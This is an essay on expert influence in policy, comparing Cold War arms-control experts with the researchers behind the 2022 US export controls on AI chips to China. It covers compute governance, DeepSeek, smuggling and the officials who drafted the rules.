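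In 1963 the Senate voted 80 to 19, over Teller's opposition, to approve a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Cameron (2020) reports in *What History Can Teach* that McNamara told senators the treaty could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which remained legal. The country conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and the weapons laboratories kept much of what Teller had wanted to protect.

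In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave a group of outside specialists access to secret intelligence so that they could write a competing estimate of Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the panel, known as Team B, whose members included Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official. They concluded that the CIA had underestimated Soviet ambitions and that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Some of their forecasts were far too high. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had. By then Pipes had served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, and Nitze had led American arms negotiators in Geneva.

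Team B had credentials, a causal theory and a policy aim, so it met many of Haas's criteria for an epistemic community. Uncertain officials may need experts, but that need does not determine which ones they choose.

Nitze also adopted the arms controllers' vocabulary. In a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he warned that large Soviet land-based missiles threatened "strategic stability". *Negotiating Primacy* describes how American officials came to use the term mainly for dangers from Soviet weapons, and played down the ability of their own new missiles to destroy Soviet forces. By American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its long-range nuclear warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had only 24 per cent. A rule that treated land-based missiles as the main danger would therefore restrict the Soviet Union much more than the United States.

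### Did the experts cause the treaty?

It is strange for two governments to want a treaty against defending their own cities, and this is the best evidence for Adler's account. The preamble gives reasons that experts had developed years before either government accepted them: limits on missile defence would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

But some American officials reached the same policy without the theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, saw missile defence as a field in which American technology could win. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with a dozen major sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first two sites, and the Vice President broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress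 would not fund the rest any time soon, and then supported a treaty that would limit Soviet missile defences to the level Congress would allow at home.

The next summer the Senate seemed more willing to fund additional sites, and the two men regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon began demanding four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon settled for equal numbers because he thought Moscow would accept nothing else. The Pentagon's position had consistently followed what it expected Congress to do, and stability theory had little visible effect on it.

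Nixon had his own reasons for wanting an arms agreement. Cameron argues that protest against the Vietnam War had grown into a wider revolt against military spending and the Cold War, and that by late 1970 the White House needed a success in at least one area of foreign policy. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, also describes Nixon and Kissinger as wanting a deal to improve relations with Moscow. Nixon privately shared many of the critics' doubts about the agreements, but he used the arms controllers' arguments to defend the agreements in public. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Cameron's book *The Double Game* examines a similar tension between presidents' private convictions and public politics, drawing on declassified conversations from the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon years.

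Cost and technology mattered too. The army declared its one Safeguard site fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. The treaty allowed the United States to keep the site, so the country might have built little missile defence even without a treaty. The Pugwash case study, though sympathetic to Pugwash, treats two possibilities on the Soviet side as about equally likely. One is that Soviet technical advisers had all given up on missile defence, in which case the leaders could have signed away a useless weapon without hearing any arms-control theory. The other is that some advisers were still optimistic, in which case the scientists' warnings may have been decisive.

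On offensive missiles, by contrast, the experts' advice clashed with an American advantage. A missile that carries several independently aimed warheads can destroy several enemy missiles, which makes a first strike more attractive. Stability theory therefore implied that such missiles should be limited, as well as defences. But the United States was ahead in this technology, and the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles did not restrict it. The Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 of these warheads when the agreement expired in 1977. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators had argued about numbers and neglected technology.

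The rival explanations are incomplete. Prominent scientists, including former presidential advisers, had testified against missile defence in 1969, so some of the doubts in Congress came from experts. They testified mostly about whether the system would work, which suggests that technical judgement may have mattered more than deterrence theory. Inside the government, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the State Department had pressed for a ban from the start of Nixon's term, so when Congress forced Laird to reconsider, they already had a proposal he could support.

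The experts probably helped make missile defence something governments would negotiate over. Money, Congress and a president who needed a success determined when the United States would accept limits and how strict they would be. Adler's account allows for some of this, since he argues that governments select ideas for political reasons, but it overstates the experts' influence if read as an explanation of the whole treaty.

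### How the compute network compares

| | Arms-control community | Compute network |
|---|---|---|
| Home institutions | RAND, Harvard, MIT | Universities and think tanks, including CSET |
| Main uncertainty | How a nuclear war might start | What advanced AI will be able to do, and for whom |
| Entry into government | Kennedy hired several members, and Congress created a new agency | Some members took White House jobs, and an existing office, BIS, wrote the rule |
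| Instrument | A treaty that the Senate approved | A regulation in force before public comment ended |
| Who accepted limits | Both superpowers | The United States imposed them on sales to China |
| Experts on the other side | Soviet scientists with access to leaders | No known Chinese partners in designing the controls |
| Time from early arguments to policy | 11 to 14 years | About four years |

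Some of the similarity may come from imitation. *Linkpost: The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended Adler's essay and described its scientists and strategists as similar in many ways to the effective altruism community. The Pugwash case study, posted on the same forum, concluded that philanthropists should be more optimistic about unofficial diplomacy. If people in the compute network sought government jobs because they believed this had worked before, their choice is little evidence of whether it is an effective way to change policy.

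Officials could check the compute network's claim about chip supply without taking a view on the dangers of future AI, because the claim concerned the present. Nuclear strategists, by contrast, had to reason about a war that had never happened, and much of AI safety concerns systems that do not exist yet.

The largest difference from the chip controls is that arms control was a bargain. American experts had to find limits that Moscow would also see as useful, and they needed Soviet colleagues who could explain the idea at home. When Soviet leaders changed their minds, that is also fairly good evidence that the arguments persuaded them, because they had no wish to please American experts. The chip controls didn't need China's consent, so the argument for them faced no similar test. Chinese and Western scientists meet unofficially to discuss AI risks, but one of the best-known series of meetings,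 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began only in October 2023, a year after the controls.

The ABM Treaty also restricted American forces, whereas the October 2022 controls let American developers buy as many chips as they could afford. In this respect, the controls are closer to what Maurer calls arms control for "advantage", in which a country tries to limit its rival more than itself. Laird wanted this from the missile talks, and the arms controllers in the State Department opposed him. But even Laird had to offer Moscow something, so the Cold War export controls on computers are a closer precedent for a restriction that one side imposes on the other.

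The compute network did not necessarily pass up an easy bargain. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. Contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To verify an AI agreement, inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and economic secrets. This objection is weaker for a bargain about hardware, because chips are easier to count than software.

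## The argument for governing AI through compute

Chips are easier to count than software and much harder to copy. Much of the reasoning that later writers built on these differences already appears in three publications from the first half of 2018. None of them proposed cutting China off from AI chips.

### Three texts from 2018

On 21 February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how people might use AI to do harm. They doubted that limiting the spread of AI code would be enough, because not everyone would comply and a well-funded attacker could steal it. That left open what else a government might limit. Two of them, Carrick Flynn and Helen Toner, soon went to CSET, and three others, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, helped write the fullest statement of compute governance six years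 later.

Hwang (2018) suggested an answer a month later in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, thought most studies of AI's social effects mentioned faster chips only as one cause of recent progress. But chips also affect who can build AI and which governments can influence it. Hwang wrote that, compared with software and data, hardware is "more centralized, more able to be monitored" and harder to hide from regulators. Governments could use this advantage through export controls, trade policy, support for domestic chipmaking or technical standards. The problems Hwang had in mind ranged from privacy and consumer safety to corporate power and conflict between states.

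Hwang also warned that the advantage might not last. Researchers were looking for training methods that needed fewer examples and less computation, and anyone who feared losing access to chips would have another reason to fund that work.

In May, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) added estimates of how much computation had gone into well-known AI systems that used a lot of it for their time. Where a paper described the model in enough detail, the analysts counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they assumed the chips had reached, usually a third. They could use both methods for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that trained on two graphics cards for five or six days, and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP respectively.

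OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Had it doubled every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI concluded that people should prepare for far more capable systems, and later recommended more public money for academic research. It didn't suggest restricting chips, but it had shown that outsiders could measure computation fairly well, which they could not do for data or algorithms, the other ingredients of AI progress.

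### From the properties of chips to the powers of government

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) turned these observations into a full argument. Its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere.

Their starting premise is that more compute makes AI more capable. Much of the evidence comes from "scaling laws", regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes. In simplified form,

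L = a ÷ Cᵇ,

where C is the training compute, L measures the model's error in predicting the next word, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11 per cent. That may look like a poor return, but the improvement has continued as compute has grown by many factors of ten, and companies have kept paying for it. Sastry and colleagues put the doubling time since 2010 at about six months, slower than OpenAI's figure but still a fourfold increase every year. Scaling laws predict this average error much better than they predict any particular ability, which may appear suddenly.

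The argument then relies on four properties that make compute practical to govern:

- Detectability: a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and a large data centre needs permits, cooling and a grid connection that outsiders can notice.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do this with an algorithm once people have copied it, as the US government discovered in the 1970s when it tried to restrict a method of encryption.
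- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. They have no comparable measure of researchers' talent.
- Supply chain concentration: a government can reach most of the supply through a few firms, such as TSMC and ASML.

The paper argues that compute can give governments three powers. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI, for example through reports from cloud companies or a register of chips. Allocation means influencing who builds what, by subsidizing some users' access to chips or denying access to others. Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations, perhaps with chips that refuse to join a large cluster without permission. The paper describes its enforcement ideas as highly speculative.

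Governments usually regulate products when companies sell them or people use them. Sastry and colleagues thought this would be too late for the most dangerous AI models. Once trained, a model can be stolen or run on a few dozen chips, and it could cause some harms inside the company before its release. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so it is much easier to detect. The researchers wanted to leave ordinary computing alone, and estimated that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

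At most, this shows that a government could govern AI through compute, not which governments should do so or for what purpose. The authors disagreed about which measures were desirable, and they worried about privacy and about officials or companies misusing the new powers. A regulator able to stop a reckless company could use the same information to protect a favoured one from competition.

### Keeping a rival from the frontier

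Advocates of denial argue that a government should keep a rival from building the most capable AI by blocking sales of the chips it needs. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* attributes the appeal of this approach to strategic planners' expectation that the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across a wide range of tasks, will dominate for a very long time. Export controls are meant to slow China while American investment speeds up progress at home.

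Some arguments for denying access to chips concern actors other than China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares chips to fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and proposes keeping chips from "rogue actors". The United States and China could in principle share that aim, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

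Denial to a rival state uses most of the premises about chips, but needs others about politics:

| Premise | Overseeing AI development | Denying AI to a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| More compute makes AI more capable | Needed | Needed |
| Large clusters are detectable | Needed to find training runs | Useful for catching smugglers |
| Chips are excludable | Needed only for some kinds of enforcement | Needed |
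| Compute is quantifiable | Needed to decide who must report | Needed to decide which chips to restrict |
| Few firms control the supply | Useful | Needed, and the firms must be in friendly countries |
| The rival's AI is more dangerous than its reaction to denial | Not needed | Needed |
| The resulting lead will last long enough to matter | Not needed | Needed |

A person can accept everything Sastry and colleagues say about chips and still oppose the export controls. They themselves listed several drawbacks of denying chips to whole countries, including greater international tension and the loss of beneficial uses.

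The United States restricted exports of computing hardware before researchers had developed much of the theory of compute governance. In 2018, Hwang described denial as an existing American practice. Exporters already needed approval to send powerful computers to some countries, and the government had blocked processors for Chinese supercomputers in 2015. CSET researchers and NSCAI proposed wider restrictions on chip technology between 2019 and 2021, and the controls followed in October 2022. The paper by Sastry and colleagues appeared in 2024, and most of the work it cites on chip registers, reports from cloud companies and checks built into chips dates from 2023.

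*Self-Destructing Models*, a machine-learning paper published in November 2022, a month after the export controls, described them as "following researchers' suggestions" and named Flynn as one of those researchers. "Following" may only mean "after", and the paper offered no evidence that the suggestions led to the controls. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023) listed export controls alongside limits on each organization's compute and compulsory disclosure of large AI projects, and called hardware controls a blunt instrument. By 2024, Sastry and colleagues could cite the October 2022 controls as evidence that governments were already governing compute.

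Policy therefore helped shape the theory, as well as the other way round. But publication dates are imperfect evidence of this, because researchers may have discussed the wider theory privately for years before publishing it.

### Algorithms, DeepSeek and distillation

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which weakens the premise that compute determines capability. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After four years it would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, only twice as much as GPT-3, and each operation would probably cost less too. Some specialized models need little compute to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP.

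Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips. As long as extra compute keeps improving results, these companies will stay ahead and regulators can still find them. This is a good answer if the aim is to know who will build the most capable model, but it doesn't help much if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, which more and more people will eventually reach. Algorithmic progress is therefore a bigger problem for people who worry about terrorists using AI than for people who worry about China's relative position.

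The best-known challenge to the controls came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time, and anyone could download it. It used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier.

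A month before V3 appeared, *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) had argued that advances in machine learning were eroding the American advantage. It also predicted that Chinese companies would respond to each tightening of the rules by using the best chips that were still legal. DeepSeek's success fits this well. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the October 2022 controls and could sell to China until the rules changed a year later.

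For the same reason, V3 is weak evidence that Chinese companies can do without advanced American chips. It shows that the first version of the controls left a large gap and that a skilled team could reach an earlier standard with less compute, as one would expect from algorithmic progress. GLM-5, a later model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is harder for supporters of the controls to explain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) reports that GLM-5 matched the coding abilities of American systems and relied entirely on Chinese chips. It is still unclear how many chips the model required and how much Zhipu learned from other companies' models.

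Distillation lets a company benefit from a competitor's compute without access to its chips. The company sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Chips may be excludable, but it is much harder to exclude a company from what a model has learned if anyone can pay to use the model. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls at the National Security Council, uses this to argue for keeping them, his colleague Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China. If American companies let fewer people use their best models, he argues, distillation will become harder and a shortage of chips will matter more. That is plausible, but it means the effectiveness of the chip controls now depends partly on how American companies release their models, which the controls don't cover.

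### Smuggling, inference and Chinese factories

Chips are small and valuable, so people smuggle them. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres. A large cluster should be easier to find, but CSIS warns that China could put one beside an aluminium smelter or a hydroelectric dam, where the cluster's electricity use would not stand out.

The importance of smuggling is hard to judge. CSIS left smuggled chips out of its estimate of China's supply because it could not count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the most advanced chips, but also notes that buyers have obtained chips through third countries. Belfield was a main author of the 2024 paper, so his assessment is not independent. The better argument for the controls is that they don't have to stop every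 chip, because a few hundred smuggled chips would be useful to a university but not enough to train a leading model.

The early texts were mostly about training, but companies use most of their AI compute for inference, or running finished models. Before 2022 Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning work, and Nvidia's estimate was 80 to 90 per cent. A model can also produce better results by doing more computation when it answers a question, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. Regulators can therefore infer less about what a model can do from its training compute than they once could.

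Export controls also do little to stop someone who only wants to run or adapt a model that is already public, as *Self-Destructing Models* pointed out. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and $200. But serving millions of users, or running thousands of AI agents at once, takes many chips. A country that had copied the best American model but lacked chips could run far fewer copies of it. The growth of inference makes limits on compute harder to use against small groups, but may make them more effective against a whole country.

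The premise about concentrated supply has a different weakness, because restricting chip sales may end that concentration. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and Huawei can spend the money on better chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS has replied that China was trying to become independent long before the October 2022 export controls. Hwang's paper supports this by citing China's 2014 plan for its chip industry, which called for $100 billion to $150 billion in public and private investment.

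But the export controls gave companies a reason to buy inferior Chinese chips, which a government plan alone does not do. The controls probably increased demand for those chips while making them harder to manufacture, since the restrictions also covered factory equipment. Huawei has reportedly tested a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, with production planned for 2027. If that succeeds, the United States will lose much of its leverage over China, and so will anyone who hoped to use the same supply chain to enforce safety rules.

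### Timelines and the size of the lead

The value of a lead depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI will soon reach superintelligence, meaning it would substantially surpass people at all intellectual tasks. If superintelligence was coming soon, they wanted the United States to tighten the controls as far as it could enforce them.

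In a February 2026 commentary, Brookings agreed that this was the important question but gave the opposite answer. It argued that progress from larger models had stalled, so strict controls would cut American companies off from their best customers in China and leave the market to Chinese chipmakers, without securing a decisive advantage. It therefore defended President Trump's December 2025 decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

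The claim about a wall soon looked wrong. By spring Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that it said could outperform people at some hacking tasks, and AI kept improving quickly for the rest of the year. The conditional argument is still sound, because someone who expects a long plateau has much less reason to give up the sales.

Even so, a short timeline doesn't automatically favour the controls. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. More than half of China's were American chips modified for sale there. CSIS thought the totals mattered less than whether one Chinese company could gather enough chips for a single training run. Training GPT-4 had taken about 25,000 chips. The largest American clusters had since grown to about 100,000, and China could match those and possibly clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. The shortage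 would become decisive only when one run needed millions of chips, which experts expected by 2030.

If these estimates are right, superintelligence in 2027 would come too early for the controls to have their full effect. If it came in 2040, China might already have its own advanced chip industry. Denying China chips would work best if superintelligence arrived between those dates. The chip shortage could still hurt China sooner, because AI companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers.

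Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, defended the controls in the *Washington Post* in January 2023 because it seemed plausible that they would keep China from the most advanced AI and give the United States a big lead. By spring 2026 he was arguing in the *New York Times* that they had failed. He told *The Wire China* that the controls had slowed China a little, but that it was only six months behind. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026. That lead is much smaller than he had hoped for, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them.

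Mallaby had also visited China for eight days to promote a book about AI. Friends who had worked on the controls in the Biden administration had led him to expect little interest in AI safety there, but people kept raising it unprompted. He had about 30 conversations, mostly with researchers and technology companies, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would agree to. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but going faster.

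His other reason was that he had worried mainly about China itself in 2022 but now gave more weight to criminals and terrorists, who could download a model as capable as Mythos if a Chinese company published it. An American lead would not prevent that, but an agreement with China might. McGuire disagreed, partly because he expected the shortage of chips to hold China back more as AI systems grew.

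Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a deal under which both governments reviewed new models and kept the most dangerous ones from being published. Beijing would want such a deal only if the controls were still doing it real harm, and McGuire could fairly count that as a point in the controls' favour.

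## How researchers and their proposals entered the White House

Several officials who designed the October 2022 controls had come from CSET or from NSCAI, the commission that Congress created to study AI and national security. Gregory Allen of CSIS, quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), called these the two most influential institutions outside the government on the subject. Their ideas reached the White House through published papers, the commission's report and the appointment of their staff. The papers and the report are public, but most of what is known about the decisions that followed comes from former officials, many of whom spoke anonymously.

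### A think tank for national security officials

Georgetown University opened CSET in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation's public page for the grant, explains that its staff put great weight on the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research organization of the US intelligence agencies. People in defence and intelligence told the foundation that he was well informed and credible. He had also worked for many years in global health, and the foundation believed that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible.

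His founding team had similarly mixed backgrounds. William Hannas had analysed Chinese science and technology for the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon. Helen Toner had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written a book on cybersecurity.

The foundation expected governments to intervene in AI more often and wanted them to have good advice when they did. Its staff agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority. A country that is ahead can still suffer an accident or stumble into an arms race, and the staff thought that "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such risks much worse. They also worried that CSET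 might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation.

At the launch, Matheny told The Washington Post that technologists often overlook the details of policy and policymakers often overlook the details of technology (*Georgetown Launches Think Tank on Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019).

One of CSET's stated goals, which it repeated in its own reports, was to prepare its staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". The later move into government was therefore part of a published plan. But Open Philanthropy did not mention export controls in its case for the grant. It was paying to get informed people into policy roles, and their recommendations about chips were still undecided.

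### What the 2020 papers proposed

In February 2020, Tarun Chhabra and four CSET colleagues proposed ten ways for the United States to work with its allies on AI (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020). One proposal in their report, *Agile Alliances*, was to "exploit hardware chokepoints". The allies would restrict parts of the chip supply chain so that China would probably keep depending on imported AI chips. They named Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands as the best partners.

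Imbrie and colleagues' main reason was "digital authoritarianism", the use of technology to watch and censor a population. They cited an estimate that more than 100 countries bought Chinese or Russian surveillance and censorship equipment, received training in it or imitated the methods. They also warned that military rivals might rush to use AI without enough testing. Chips were a small part of their broad programme, which also included several proposals for shared safety standards and joint research.

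Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn made a much more detailed proposal that April in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020). They pointed out that firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold over 90 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Chinese firms about 2 per cent. They wanted the three governments to refuse, as a rule, to license exports of the most important tools to China. The highest priority was lithography machines that could make transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller. Chipmakers label each generation of chips by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. The best factories were then moving to 5 nanometres, and China's leading chipmaker had just begun to produce a few chips at 14.

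Without new machines or foreign repair services, Chinese factories would eventually have to stop making the better chips. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when weighted by chip quality. They expected little long-term harm to the toolmakers, because the world would need as many chips as before and factories elsewhere would buy the machines instead. For these figures, they assumed that Chinese firms could not keep the old machines running themselves. The plan also needed all three governments to take part.

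They recommended that chip sales to China continue for peaceful commercial purposes, but not to its armed forces or surveillance system. They feared that a ban would send Chinese customers to Chinese factories. In a footnote citing a memo Flynn had written in February, they therefore advised that chip controls "may be inadvisable" until the equipment controls had worked. After that, China would have no suppliers outside the democracies, which could then refuse particular buyers.

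Their concerns included hypersonic weapons, new nuclear weapons, autonomous drones and surveillance. AI was one of several, and they made no argument about AI systems escaping human control. A later brief, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, added that control over chip production would let democracies ensure that the technologies were developed "safely and ethically". This argument is closer to the concerns of CSET's funder, but it depends on the democracies themselves being careful.

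Khan and Flynn's paper extended a policy that already had some support in Washington. After pressure from the Trump administration, the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and the two researchers praised this decision as a good start.

### A commission with a seat in Congress's debates

NSCAI gave similar proposals more official standing. Matheny was a commissioner while he directed CSET, and Chris McGuire, a State Department employee on loan to the commission, was its director of research. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended export controls on China, including controls on chipmaking equipment that the United States would coordinate with its allies.

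The commissioners' case for working with allies was mostly about political systems. NSCAI warned that the United States could not counter the technological ambitions of authoritarian rivals alone. The dangers it listed included lost market share for Western firms, Chinese influence over countries that used Chinese infrastructure, and new tools of repression.

Officials can ignore a think-tank paper more easily than the advice of a body Congress created. The commission also had to address all of national security policy, so its report brought chips to the attention of people who would not have looked for a paper on lithography. But its support for equipment controls was not fully independent confirmation of CSET's case, since Matheny had a leading role in both organizations.

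McGuire later told The Wire China that the researchers had found a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown, in its campaign against Huawei, that the government had the legal tools to use it.

### The appointments of 2021

By 2021, Matheny, Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan and McGuire had joined the Biden administration, working in the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science.

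The most detailed account of their work there is Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia's history of Biden's China policy, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, a job he held in both offices at once. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and McGuire joined his team. Working with the NSC's international economists, Chhabra and McGuire led the search for chokepoints in the supply chain and for legal powers to exploit them.

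Chivvis and Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials. The Wire China's reporters, Noah Berman and Eliot Chen, spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. The two accounts overlap. Chivvis and Hsia cite the earlier Wire China article for several points and thank Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan for their help. A claim that appears in both accounts may therefore come from the same few people, who had reason to present their own work as important and well planned. Chivvis and Hsia mention the danger of self-aggrandizement.

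Several former officials told Berman and Chen that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy. He had to secure cooperation from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, none of which reported to him. A former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra knew what he wanted from his first day and stretched existing law as far as it would go. This praise is more persuasive than it would be from an NSC colleague, because Commerce sometimes argued against him.

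The new officials were told to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, according to The Wire China, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed them. It is unclear who first gave the instruction. Someone senior may already have wanted equipment controls, or the researchers may have persuaded Sullivan before the election, in which case they influenced policy before they became officials.

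Once in office, the researchers could also change their published proposals when they saw new evidence or a new opportunity, as they did with their advice about selling chips.

### From chipmaking tools to the chips themselves

By the summer of 2021, Chhabra's team had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, which the NSC's cabinet-level committee approved. An initial plan for the controls was ready late that year. One anonymous former senior White House official gave both dates in a September 2025 interview with Chivvis and Hsia.

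Other sources give them some support. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't use the foreign direct product rule against Russia if it was planning to use it against China. The government did so when Russia invaded Ukraine two months later. According to the GAO's report, which is an official record, the NSC gave BIS information in January 2022. The report also suggests that the White House had a fairly developed plan before BIS began drafting.

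The plan had grown since the transition. It still covered equipment, but it now covered AI chips too, and the team meant to use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from supplying them. It differed from the 2020 proposal in several ways:

| | Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | October 2022 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Deny key tools, with priority for lithography at 45 nanometres and below | Restrict tools for the most advanced chips, at 14 nanometres and below for processors |
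| AI chips | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use | Presumption of denial for the most advanced chips |
| Order | Tools first, with chip controls later if needed | Both at once |
| Allies | Japan and the Netherlands act with the United States | The United States acts first |

Compared with the proposal, the controls were milder on tools and much harsher on chips. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, stressed that Chinese factories could still make older chips, at 28 nanometres and above, for products such as washing machines.

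One reason for the change was the White House team's belief that small measures taken early would have large effects later. A former White House official told Chivvis and Hsia that this belief rested on an assumed exponential relationship between computing power and AI capabilities over time. Scaling laws don't quite support that assumption, because ten times as much compute reduces a model's error only modestly. The argument makes more sense as a claim about how fast a country can add compute. Suppose two countries start level, and one increases its AI compute fourfold every year while the other, cut off from the best chips, only doubles its own. After three years the first has 64 times its starting compute and the second has eight times. If the second country instead lost half its chips once and then grew as fast as its rival, it would stay at half its rival's compute. The case for acting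 early therefore depends on the controls slowing China's compute growth year after year.

There was also a practical reason. Equipment controls work slowly because factories can keep using the machines they have. Such controls also don't stop Chinese companies from buying chips abroad. Early in 2022, Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it, and while China's own chip factories were still weak.

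### Treasury and Commerce object

The Treasury made the strongest case against the plan. Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. A former senior Treasury official told Chivvis and Hsia that the dispute over "where to draw the line" came from different worldviews. The Treasury expected China to catch up in any case. In its view, the United States would have leverage if Chinese companies still relied on American chips when that happened, but a ban would push them to build their own chip industry.

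This was close to the warning in Khan and Flynn's footnote. The NSC team's answer was to restrict the tools at the same time, so that Chinese factories would struggle to replace the chips their customers could no longer import. The team relied on research from CSET and NSCAI, which had found that China lacked the expertise to build the tools itself. Like Allen, officials argued that China was already trying to do without American technology.

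According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department sided with the NSC, while Commerce and the US Trade Representative leaned towards the Treasury. Nearly everyone accepted that there should be some controls, but they disagreed about how far to go and whether the controls would work. Biden eventually sided with the NSC, apparently because he thought it common sense not to sell China technology that could endanger American lives. Former officials also remember him asking for a "scalpel" and for narrow, tailored measures, though four people recalled him saying "Go for the jugular" about economic and technological competition in general.

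Commerce mattered more than the Treasury because BIS had to write the rule. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had chosen Estevez to run BIS. He had spent more than 36 years in public service, much of it in senior logistics and weapons-buying jobs at the Pentagon. He explained how he was recruited at a public event held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, transcribed in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Raimondo called him first. A week later Ash Carter, a former defence secretary and his mentor, told him that she was asking about him and that he had better accept. Estevez did not say who had first suggested him to her. He said she wanted him partly because he looked at exports from a national security perspective and was not an export control lawyer.

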